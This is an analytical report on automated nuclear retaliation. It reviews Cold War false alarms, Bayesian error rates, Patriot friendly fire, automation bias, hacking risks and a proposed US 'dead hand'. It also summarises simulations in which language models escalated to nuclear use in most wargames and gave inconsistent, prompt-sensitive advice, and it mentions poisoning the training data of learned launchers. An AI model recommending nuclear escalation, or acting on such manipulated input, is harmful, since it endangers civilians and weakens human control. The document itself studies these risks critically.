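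Officers checked the display against the sensors, as Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told President Carter in a memo included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected none. Staff at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command noticed discrepancies within 60 seconds, and a threat assessment conference concluded in under six minutes that the alarm was false. According to Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, at least ten fighters still took off in response, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without him on board.

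### The faulty chip of 1980

NORAD tested its communication lines by constantly sending other command posts a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the numbers of missiles. In 1980 a chip in the equipment that prepared these messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s. On 28 May the display at SAC showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody acted.

The fault returned on 3 June at about 2.25 a.m. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs the sequence from declassified documents. SAC's display showed two submarine missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. Within about two minutes, SAC had ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. The display cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Later the Pentagon's display showed 200 submarine missiles and then 220 land-based ones, all of which had supposedly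 already landed.

Staff at every command post concluded within minutes that the data were false, according to Hart and Goldwater. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no plausible pattern, and different posts had different counts. The threat assessment conference still took 32 minutes to close. Three days later NORAD ran the same equipment again to find the fault. The false warnings reappeared, despite new software meant to catch them, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

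### Petrov and the satellite alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight Moscow time on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite reported a missile launch from the United States, and then several more. The computer raised its alarm level to "missile attack". Forden explains that the sun, the satellite and the American missile fields had lined up so as to maximise the sunlight reflected from high clouds.

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the satellite command centre that night. His crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction, but the satellite's visual picture did not confirm a launch. Petrov also thought a surprise attack was unlikely, the United States would not start a war with only five missiles, and the new satellite system was not yet reliable. He told his superiors that the alarm was false, by his own account two minutes after it began.

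Podvig thinks popular accounts exaggerate when they credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. The alarm had apparently gone up the chain of command automatically, and several higher command centres would have assessed it. He thinks they would probably have recognised it as false whatever Petrov reported. Even if they had believed it, Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions before retaliating.

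PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020) is harsher, arguing that Petrov was supposed to report the signal and leave the analysis to the next command centre up, and that his story changed between interviews. It also cites a retired general who said that the satellites were still being tested, although Podvig writes that the military had formally accepted them in December 1982. Chatham House, by contrast, argues that the alarm "could very easily have resulted in retaliation", because both arsenals were on near hair-trigger alert and distrust was unusually high.

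Podvig's account has better support, because it rests on what is known of Soviet launch procedures. Petrov's report still had value, since he could not know what his superiors would do with a confirmed alarm. But if Podvig is right, the main protection was a policy of waiting for explosions before retaliating, and a launcher triggered by missile warnings would have removed that policy as well as the officer.

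### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995 a Norwegian and American team launched a research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. It was larger than any earlier rocket from the site and climbed to about 1,500 kilometres. Officers at the Olenegorsk radar station in north-western Russia thought its altitude and range resembled those of an American Trident II submarine missile, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022). Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice apparently never reached the radar operators.

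Officers tracked the rocket and saw that it was not heading for Russia. Most accounts say this took minutes, though one Russian newspaper reported half an hour. President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) quotes a former CIA official who called the incident the most dangerous moment of the missile age, and Podvig, who rates the danger at three out of ten. Podvig doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin that day and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene afterwards.

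### Which triggers would have fired?

The table shows how three versions of a missile-warning trigger, and a detonation trigger, would have responded to the four alarms. For 1980, it assumes the launcher would have taken its data from the display at SAC.

| Alarm | Any reported missile | At least 100 missiles | Satellites and radars must both report missiles directly | Explosions and lost contact |
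|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test scenario, 1979 | Fires | Fires | Does not fire | Does not fire |
| Faulty chip, 1980 | Fires | Fires | Does not fire | Does not fire |
| Satellite alarm, 1983 | Fires | Does not fire | Does not fire | Does not fire |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Fires | Does not fire | Probably does not fire | Does not fire |

A launcher that required a minimum number of incoming missiles would not have fired in 1983 or 1995. But Forden points out that the sunlight in 1983 could have produced hundreds of false detections instead of a handful. A high threshold would also prevent the launcher from responding to a single missile that exploded high in the atmosphere to blind Russian radars before the main attack. The possibility of such an attack was one reason the 1995 rocket worried Russian officers.

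Where the launcher gets its data matters as much as the threshold. In June 1980 the chip corrupted the numbers after NORAD had finished its analysis, so NORAD's display never showed the false missiles. A launcher connected at NORAD would have stayed inactive, while an identical one at SAC would have fired. The designers could also require a reading to last for a minute, which would have screened out the six-second alarm of 28 May, but perhaps not the longer one on 3 June.

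The detonation trigger does best because nothing exploded and the command posts could still communicate. However, all four alarms began in missile-warning equipment, so they are a weak test of a system that relies on other sensors. Those sensors may also share equipment with the warning system. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by the congressional audit office, shows that the computer that received the 1979 test scenario also processed reports of nuclear explosions. A longer scenario might have included simulated explosions, and in 1980 a display showed missiles that had "already impacted". In either case, only the requirement that command posts lose contact would have prevented a launch.

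A detonation trigger could also have false alarms. In September 1977 a nuclear-armed missile caught fire and exploded while a Soviet crew was loading it onto a submarine in Kamchatka. The warhead landed in the water undamaged, according to Podvig. If it had detonated, there would have been a real nuclear explosion without an attack, and it might also have cut communications nearby. A nuclear explosion and lost communications are therefore not fully independent conditions, and a designer would need to require several explosions in different places to exclude this kind of accident.

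### How often is an alarm right?

Even a very good sensor can be wrong most of the time if attacks are rare enough. Bayes' rule shows how to combine the quality of the sensor with the chance of an attack. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is *p*, the sensor detects a share *d* of attacks, and it gives a false alarm on a share *f* of the days without one. The chance that an alarm is real is then

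*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

A hypothetical sensor might detect 99 per cent of attacks and give a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years. In quiet times, with a one-in-a-million chance of attack each day, a million days would bring about one real alarm and 100 false ones, so only about 1 per cent of alarms would be real. In a crisis with a one-in-a-thousand chance of attack each day, the same number of days would bring 990 real alarms and about 100 false ones, so about 91 per cent would be real.

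The American system did much worse than this imaginary sensor in 1979 and 1980. Its displays falsely showed a mass attack on four days in 18 months, or about one day in 137. At that rate, an alarm in the same crisis would be right only about 12 per cent of the time. A single faulty chip caused the false alarms on three of those days, so the long-run rate of false alarms was probably lower, but an automatic system would still have had to get through those months without retaliating by mistake.

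People can improve on these odds by using information that the alarm leaves out, as Petrov did when he considered how few missiles it showed. Suppose that one real attack in 100 would begin with as few as five missiles, but that half of all false alarms would look that small. Seeing only five would then cut the odds of a real attack by a factor of 50, and the probability that an alarm in a crisis is real would fall from 91 per cent to about 17 per cent.

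A designer could build that reasoning into a machine by setting a minimum number of missiles. It is harder to allow for causes of false alarms that nobody has foreseen. In January 1978, for instance, the commander of a Soviet radar site in the Far East ran training data through the live computer during a demonstration for a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. The General Staff received an alarm of a missile attack from China. An army command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed missiles were due to land.

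### What a second sensor adds

American officers look for agreement between satellites and radars. If two of the imaginary sensors failed independently, both would give a false alarm on the same day once in 100 million days. A double alarm in quiet times would then signal a real attack about 99 per cent of the time. But requiring both alarms would raise the share of real attacks missed from 1 to 2 per cent.

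The improvement shrinks quickly if some false alarms have a cause that affects both sensors. The table shows the chance that a double alarm is real.

| Share of each sensor's false alarms with a common cause | Quiet times | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 9% | 99% |
| All | 1% | 91% |

In quiet times, even one shared failure in 100 halves the value of a double alarm. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 came from shared failures. The sensors were working, but equipment further along was faulty and could have made any number of them appear to agree. Officers recognized the alarms as false because they could check some of the sensor data separately. An automatic launcher would need the same separate connections to the sensors, and a hacker who could reach both the main and separate connections would defeat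 this check.

Engineers can remove a common cause once they know about it. After the 1979 alarm, the Air Force built a separate facility for testing software, and after 1980 NORAD changed the format of its line-check message. GAO later told Congress that the repairs to procedures, equipment and a 46-cent chip had cost over $16 million. But the repairs made after the 1979 alarm did not prevent the chip failure seven months later. GAO warned in a 1981 review that some false reports of launches could recur because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions".

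### The break-even rule

Automation can prevent some attacks by strengthening deterrence, but it can also launch some by mistake. If a prevented attack and a mistaken launch would do equal harm, automation helps only if it prevents more attacks than it launches by mistake. If the harms differ, the number of prevented attacks and the number of mistaken launches each have to be multiplied by the harm one such event would do before they are compared.

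If a launcher fired whenever the single imaginary sensor gave an alarm, a million days in quiet times would bring one attack and 100 mistaken launches. Even if the launcher deterred every attack, it would cause 100 times as many disasters as it prevented. In the crisis, a million days would bring 1,000 attacks and still about 100 mistaken launches, so the launcher would have to deter more than one attack in ten to prevent more disasters than it caused. That would be hard if most potential attackers already fear human retaliation. At the American error rate of 1979 and 1980, the launcher would make about 7,300 mistaken launches in a million days and do more harm than good even in the crisis.

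The calculation supports switching a system on only in a crisis, and only with sensors that rarely fail together. With two fully independent sensors, the system would launch by mistake once in 100 million days, and it would pass the test even in quiet times if it deterred more than one attack in 100. But nobody knows the real figures. According to RAND, an American research organisation, the United States does not appear to have a method it uses consistently to assess the risk of inadvertent nuclear war. False alarms may also be more common in a crisis.

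### Patriot in 2003

The Patriot missile-defence system shows how a mostly automatic weapon can fail when real threats are rare. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries fired on friendly aircraft in two incidents and killed three crew members. The Defense Science Board (2005), an official advisory panel, found that the operating procedure was "largely automatic" and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but the batteries faced nine ballistic missiles amid 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft.

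In one incident, a battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The battery crew's equipment sent an identification query and got no reply. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the track met every criterion for such a missile, and the crew launched in self-defence under the rules then in force. FlightGlobal reported that the crew had less than a minute to decide and were watching up to 50 tracks.

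British investigators found several causes. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the Tornado's identification equipment had failed and that programmers had set the criteria for identifying an anti-radar missile too broadly. FlightGlobal (2004) also listed the battery's firing doctrine and the crew's training.

The Patriot losses illustrate Bayes' rule. When real threats are rare, even a small error rate can make a large share of engagements mistaken. The batteries made two mistaken engagements in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000. But they engaged only nine enemy missiles, so two of their 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft, which matches the 18 per cent that the US Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. Real attacks would be even rarer for an automated retaliation system, which might run for decades without one.

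Automation also helped in Iraq, where the batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the missiles caused damage or casualties. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more oversight and control, but it did not recommend abandoning automatic operation. In the Tornado incident, though, the battery crew launched the missile themselves, so requiring a human decision would not have been enough to save the aircraft. The crew also needed better information and a reason to doubt the computer.

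### People also err, panic and disobey

The same doubt applies to the officers who handled nuclear alarms. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the machines failed in June 1980 but that people "correctly evaluated" the data and prevented any irrevocable reaction. But GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

Podvig's reconstruction supports the auditors. On 3 June NORAD assessed the data as false at 2.40 a.m., but nine minutes later the Pentagon's duty officer escalated the alarm to a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater accept the explanation that this was meant to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig calls that too generous. The conference set off its own procedures, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off 11 minutes after NORAD had dismissed the attack. On 6 June SAC knew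 the system had been producing errors, but it still ordered crews to their aircraft and kept them on alert for 13 minutes after the other command posts had finished.

In Podvig's view, these officers followed their checklists even though their sensors showed no attack. No checklist had an option for "I don't trust this thing". An officer who works this way adds little to what a machine would do. People also caused some of the alarms, by giving the Soviet demonstration in 1978 and by loading test data in 1979.

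The number of successes isn't very reassuring either. If officers mishandled half of all serious false alarms, they would still get four in a row right about one time in 16. A mistake that led to nuclear war might also have left nobody to study it, so the record is biased towards good judgement. But in most of these cases, several people would have had to make the same mistake before anyone launched a missile.

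Doubting the equipment is also dangerous, because operators who have learned to expect false alarms may dismiss a real one. A machine would act on either without delay. In the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown told Carter he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause a real one to be ignored. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the command posts could have coped if an enemy had sent false data into the system just before a real attack. The Soviet officers who ignored a mistaken alert order in the 1970s would be judged very differently if the order had been genuine.

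The break-even calculation should account for human errors by counting how many more mistaken launches a machine would cause than the people it replaces. But the mistakes of 1980 led people to start engines and make one unnecessary flight, which commanders could reverse, while a machine that made the same mistake would have launched missiles. Wrongly dismissing a real attack also does less harm to a state whose submarines can still retaliate hours later.

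## How does artificial intelligence change the risk?

Artificial intelligence could make some of the judgements that officers made during past false alarms, though retaliation can be automated without it. AI could also make states more willing to automate retaliation by making their weapons easier to find and their command networks easier to attack.

### Where AI enters nuclear command

The United States is replacing much of its old NC3 equipment. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) cites over $77 billion for replacing analogue systems with digital ones. AI software needs digital data, though this spending is not an AI budget.

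Early warning is already partly automatic. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) writes that AI could improve how the system processes, verifies and presents reports of a launch. According to The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, companies are also offering AI-enabled tracking for Golden Dome, a planned American missile shield expected to cost $185 billion. The shield's first version is due in 2028.

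The evidence on analysis and planning is thinner. The New Republic found job advertisements for AI work connected with US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces. General Dynamics wanted an engineer to simplify command and control, and the contractor DEFCON AI wanted an expert to help model the command's plans and decisions. Lockheed Martin wanted a researcher to bring AI into the nuclear deterrence mission. These advertisements show what contractors hope to build, which may differ from what officers use.

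Some uses of AI have little to do with launch decisions. The US Air Force keeps maintenance data on its Minuteman III missiles in about 60 disconnected systems and wants a single AI interface for it, according to TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI to help manage its aging nuclear missiles*.

None of these projects would give software the authority to launch. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) note in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of that decision. But a person can keep the final decision while software does more of the work leading up to it. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes AI as moving sensing, targeting and parts of judgement deeper into the system without replacing people outright.

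### Learned systems and missing data

Engineers can read a fixed rule, such as "raise the alarm if satellites and radars both report at least 100 missiles", and work out which sensor readings would satisfy it. To build a learned system, developers instead show a model many labelled examples and adjust its internal numbers, often millions of them, until its answers match the labels. Nobody writes down the resulting rule. The model may be very accurate on inputs that resemble its examples but fail on others, and its developers cannot list the failures in advance.

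This method is hard to apply to nuclear warning. Developers have records of many test flights and space launches, but no country has ever suffered a mass missile attack, so they have to simulate one. A model may then learn the peculiarities of the simulation. The false attack that appeared on American screens in 1979 was itself a simulation. A model trained on similar scenarios might have been very confident that the attack was real, because it would have matched the training examples so well.

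Long testing cannot easily fill the gap. Ten years without a false alarm would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that a new system's daily false-alarm rate was below about one in 1,200. Showing that it was below one in 10,000, the rate of the imaginary sensor used earlier, would take about 82 years without a false alarm. Engineers must test a fixed rule too, but they can also analyse it. They depend more heavily on tests for a learned system, and retraining the model could make the old results irrelevant.

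### Language models in simulated crises

Language models, which learn to generate text from huge amounts of writing, are more likely to help with analysis and planning than with reading radar data. Three studies published in 2026 tested how these models handle nuclear decisions.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the crisis, predicted the other side's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

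Models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of Payne's games. This figure excludes alerts and threats, which Payne recorded separately. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step that the game's accident rule escalated. This rule gave each nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 per cent chance of being replaced by a more extreme action than the one the model chose, and the opponent could not tell that it was an accident. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

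GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Testing it only without deadlines would have made it seem cautious.

However, the rules rewarded escalation. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The instructions described one leader as having a high tolerance for risk, and some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might not come again. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every result.

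Jensen and colleagues found much less nuclear use in a study with a different design. They asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. In those 76, the models could recommend not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its answers and threatening to use them in between 8 and 22 per cent.

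The answers were also inconsistent. The researchers asked every question five times with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, the same model chose both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Models chose nuclear threats or nuclear use 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States, though some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. The researchers used a setting that lets answers vary randomly. A designer could turn it down, which would make the model's answers more consistent but no more likely to be right.

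Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested how language affects models' advice on using nuclear weapons. Nine models each advised one side on the last move of a board game. That side could launch nuclear weapons, and its opponent had none. The instructions told the model to win and did not mention civilians or ethics. When its side was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Adding an instruction to reason in English to the English prompt raised the rate to 93 per cent, while adding one to reason in Japanese gave a rate of 37 per cent.

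| Study | Design | What counted as nuclear use | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | Three models, 21 games of up to 40 turns | Employing tactical nuclear weapons | 95% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Eight models, five answers to each question | Recommending the use of nuclear force | Under 2% of escalation answers for every model |
| Touchent | Nine models, 30 runs in each condition | Launching at an opponent that cannot retaliate | 0% to 100% of runs, depending on the model, language and state of the game |

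Much of the difference probably comes from how the studies were designed. A long game gives a model many chances to use nuclear weapons, while a single question gives it one. Touchent used a board game because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes, so those launch rates are poor evidence of what the models would advise in a real crisis.

None of the studies tested anything like an automated launcher, which would apply a preset rule to sensor data, with no judgment about whether to escalate. Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The results matter more for the planning that comes before a decision. If staff used a model to draft options for a president, its recommendation might change if they mentioned a deadline or asked the same question again.

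### When approval becomes a formality

Human oversight is a safeguard only if the person is able and willing to reject the machine's output. Automation bias, the tendency to accept that output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence, can weaken the safeguard even if the official procedure stays the same. An officer who checks a reliable system for years and finds nothing wrong has less and less reason to check carefully, and may approve a mistake out of habit when one occurs.

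Greater accuracy can make this worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Lauren Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites earlier research in which people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. To use invented numbers, suppose an old warning system gives ten false alarms a decade and officers recognise 99 per cent of them. About 0.1 a decade would get past them. Suppose a new AI system gives only one false alarm a decade, but officers trust it so much that they recognise only 80 per cent of its errors. About 0.2 a decade would then get past them, twice as many as with the old system.

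Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Each person tried to identify a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets' trust in the algorithm better matched its reliability. They were less than half as likely as the public to trust a mistaken AI, according to Defense One (2026), and scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI. Training may explain the difference, but the researchers say they cannot prove it. Fewer than half of the cadets they contacted completed the survey.

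Another experiment found too little trust in AI. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a close replica of a real AI targeting system. According to its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants tended to distrust the algorithm, especially when a strike risked high collateral damage. They distrusted it less when the system explained its recommendations.

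If people become more sceptical as the stakes rise, officers might be particularly reluctant to accept an AI's warning of nuclear attack. That reluctance would help if the warning were false, but officers might also reject a correct assessment that nothing was wrong. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

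Both experiments involved conventional targets, and the participants knew that no missiles were coming. A president would also see the evidence less directly than a targeting officer. If AI combined all the data into one assessment before anyone saw it, officers could no longer check the sensors separately, as they did to expose the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

### Hacking and false data

The fear that hackers could break into nuclear command systems is older than modern AI. Schneider and colleagues recount that *WarGames*, a 1983 film about a teenager who breaks into an American nuclear computer, inspired President Reagan to order a review of the real network. The political scientist Jon Lindsay (2020) writes that gaining covert remote control of such a network would be extremely difficult, but warns that attempts to attack it could cause confusion and miscalculation in a crisis.

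An attacker could set off an automatic launcher by feeding it false data that satisfied its trigger, without having to control the launcher itself. The state that the launcher targets would have little reason to do this, but a third country or a terrorist group might. If the launcher used machine learning, an attacker could also corrupt the examples it learns from or design an input that exploits its mistakes. Researchers have shown, for instance, that tiny changes to a picture can make an image-recognition model misidentify it.

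Hacking could also lead states to automate in the first place. Schneider and colleagues studied this with a war game that 580 people played in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up a revolt and seized a border region. In the second, it launched a wider invasion and mobilised its nuclear forces.

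The researchers randomly assigned teams to four groups. One group had a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons. Another learned that the neighbour had such a weapon against them. In the third group both sides had the weapon, and in the fourth neither did.

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and 9 per cent did in the second. All of these teams had the cyber weapon. In the second scenario, 21 per cent of teams with only the cyber weapon used nuclear weapons, compared with 11 per cent of those that also had the weakness. Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence in a cyber attack was more dangerous than fear of one. Many players whose state was vulnerable said this made them more restrained.

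But some vulnerable teams looked for ways to retaliate without their normal command network. One planned to "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces". Another authorized lower-level commanders to retaliate for a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command network. A third planned to announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, could retaliate on its own if the state suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war. These plans show that the temptation exists, but not how often real leaders would give in to it.

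The game probably overstated the power of cyber weapons. The researchers deliberately described a very effective one, which they considered unlikely to exist unless a state had a highly centralised network with few backups. Teams also never saw how the neighbour reacted, so no team had to deal with a false launch by its own automatic system. The human teams used nuclear weapons far less often than the models in Payne's games, but they made only one plan per scenario, and the rules did not let them gain territory by escalating. Differences in the design of the games may therefore explain the gap as much as differences between humans and models.

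Automating retaliation is also a poor defence against hacking. A hacker may be able to reach a launcher that stays connected to the command network, but leaders may be unable to stop one that is cut off. Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues recommend a network with fewer central hubs and more alternative routes, so that no single intrusion can disable it. On the podcast Horns of a Dilemma (2026), Schneider described a trade-off between this resilience and the efficiency of a centralised system.

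In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider (2026) writes that digital technology has made nuclear forces more effective but also potentially more vulnerable. She argues that too much of the writing on this danger rests on unfounded assumptions about what cyber weapons can do and how leaders would respond.

### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Missile submarines and mobile launchers survive mainly because an enemy does not know where they are. AI could search satellite images, sonar recordings and intercepted messages for them much faster than human analysts. John Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, warned in an article quoted by The New Republic that continuous tracking of a state's nuclear forces could make it less confident that it could retaliate. That state might then be tempted to strike first. Shanahan thought the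 problem would be worse if states combined such tracking with automated decisions or launches.

States with small arsenals should worry first. Suppose an enemy has a 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying each mobile launcher, independently of the others. A state with 100 launchers would have a 0.003 per cent chance of losing them all, but a state with ten would have a 35 per cent chance. If the enemy's success rate rose to 99 per cent, even the state with 100 launchers would have a 37 per cent chance of losing them all. The assumption of independence is also optimistic, because a new way of detecting one launcher might reveal all of them.

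Such a state could build more launchers, move them more often or use decoys. It might also consider automation, but a system like Perimeter would not solve this problem, because it needs surviving missiles to launch. To save its missiles, the state would have to launch them before the attack landed. An automatic system would then need a missile-warning trigger, and the simplest such trigger would have fired in all four false alarms examined earlier.

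American plans could add to these fears. "Left of launch" operations try to stop a missile before it takes off, by bombing the launcher, sabotaging it or hacking its controls. The New Republic reports that the general in charge of Golden Dome has said they will be part of the project. Russia and China objected to this in a joint statement. Even if the United States sees these attacks as defence, a rival could see them as preparation for a disarming first strike.

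AI may also make it easier to attack leaders. In the American and Israeli war against Iran, US forces reportedly used the Maven Smart System extensively. It combines data from many sources to identify targets, and Kahn and colleagues write that it gave commanders information within minutes that had previously taken hours or days. The New Republic credits AI-powered intelligence with helping the attackers kill Iran's supreme leader. Iran had no nuclear weapons, and finding a submarine at sea is a different problem from finding a leader on land. But a nuclear-armed government that fears a similar attack has a stronger reason to want a system like Perimeter.

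Governments could start to fear that their submarines can be tracked before the technology to do it works. A government that does not know how well a rival can track its submarines may assume the worst, and the rival has little reason to reveal what it can or cannot find.

### Could AI make nuclear forces safer?

In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisit their 2024 argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks. The clearest opportunity is reducing false alarms. If AI cut the false-alarm rate of the imaginary sensor described earlier from one day in 10,000 to one in 100,000, while still detecting 99 per cent of attacks, a larger share of its alarms would be real. That share would rise from 91 to 99 per cent in a crisis with a one-in-1,000 daily chance of attack, and from about 1 to 9 per cent in quiet times. Officers would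 benefit from the better sensor in both cases, but in quiet times a launcher that fired on every alarm would still be wrong about ten times out of 11.

AI could also give leaders more time. In Blair's timeline, the president hears the options after nine minutes and then has seven minutes to deliberate. If software cut the nine minutes to five, the president could have 11 minutes to deliberate, but only if commanders kept the same launch deadline. They could instead use the time saved to launch sooner. Conventional forces have used AI partly to strike faster. Kahn and colleagues write that AI helped the United States attack thousands of Iranian targets in a short time.

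Better intelligence might prevent a crisis from reaching that stage. Rhombus Power, an American company that uses AI to forecast security threats, says it helped calm a confrontation between India and Pakistan by identifying activity at Pakistani bases that others could have mistaken for nuclear preparations. The New Republic reports that about 25,000 of the 32,000 predictions the company's software made in 2023, or 78 per cent, were accurate. Forecasts with that record might help analysts decide where to look, but they would be far too unreliable to justify a launch.

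Designers could limit the danger by using AI only to flag possible false alarms, never to raise alarms. In June 1980, for example, software that compared the missile counts on different displays with the sensor data could have flagged the contradiction immediately. Such software might wrongly dismiss a real attack, though that is a smaller danger for a state with submarines at sea. It would be much more dangerous if its confirmation of an alarm were enough to trigger a launch.

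Some analysts think people are still the main danger. Perry World House calls it a myth that the primary risks of military AI lie in the technology itself, and Kahn and colleagues treat automation bias mainly as a problem of human behaviour and training. There is evidence for this view. A person loaded the test scenario that caused the 1979 alarm, and human players chose a "dead hand" in the war game.

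Replacing people with machines to avoid these mistakes would still leave people to choose the training data, set the threshold and decide when to switch the system on. Their errors would remain, and without an officer to approve the launch, there would be one fewer person to notice them.

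## Does the United States need an automatic nuclear response?

The best-known modern proposal for an American automated retaliation system comes from Lowther and McGiffin, who have taught nuclear deterrence to US Air Force officers. In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019), they argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons could soon leave a president too little time to respond to an attack. They described the design in more detail in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024).

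They argue that new weapons shorten the time between warning and impact, so the American command network may be too slow to detect an attack, let the president decide and get the order out. They consider other remedies too dangerous or too expensive, and conclude that the president should choose responses in advance and have a machine carry them out.

Lowther and McGiffin describe three kinds of weapon. Hypersonic cruise missiles fly under power at about five times the speed of sound, and a RAND engineer they quote says one could arrive six minutes after launch. Hypersonic glide vehicles are launched on a long-range missile, then manoeuvre through the atmosphere, which can hide their target until the last few seconds. Stealthy cruise missiles, which Russia already has, fly low, roundabout routes to avoid radar. An enemy could use them to disable the command network before the main attack.

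They also consider three alternatives to automation. The United States could build forces able to absorb a surprise attack, but it would have to accept many deaths and perhaps the loss of its leaders. It would also need to base missiles on roads and railways instead of in silos, a radical change to a modernisation plan already expected to cost $494 billion over ten years. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming, which they call antithetical to American values. Or it could place missiles near Russia and China, giving both countries equally short warning and a reason to negotiate. This would fail if either country refused to negotiate.

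In 2019 Lowther and McGiffin were tentative, writing that AI was "no panacea" and that they mainly wanted planners to face the loss of decision time. By 2024 they were firmer, and also cited the growth of the Chinese, Russian and North Korean arsenals. Larger enemy arsenals threaten more American weapons but don't leave a president less time, so their growth is a better argument for making those weapons harder to destroy than for automating retaliation.

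### What would the machine decide?

Under the 2024 proposal, a newly elected president would work through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. The system would then run in either manual or automatic mode, and the president could switch it to automatic during a crisis and warn the adversary.

| Task | Manual mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Choose responses in peacetime | President | President |
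| Detect an attack | Machine | Machine |
| Resolve disagreement between algorithms | People | People |
| Match the attack to a planned response | Machine suggests the closest | Machine selects the closest |
| Order the launch | President | Machine |

Only the automatic mode is an automated retaliation system. It could also fire earlier than Perimeter, because it would assess the incoming attack itself instead of waiting for a nuclear explosion.

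Lowther and McGiffin oppose using a general AI that could choose its own actions. They want narrow tools for particular tasks, such as recognising a missile launch in infrared data, and say that this avoids giving AI authority over the decision. The president would choose each response in advance, but the machine would determine which attack was happening. Suppose a president had chosen a limited reply to an attack on missile silos and an all-out reply to an attack on cities. If a glide vehicle hid its target until the last few seconds, the machine would have to select a reply without data showing which kind of attack it was.

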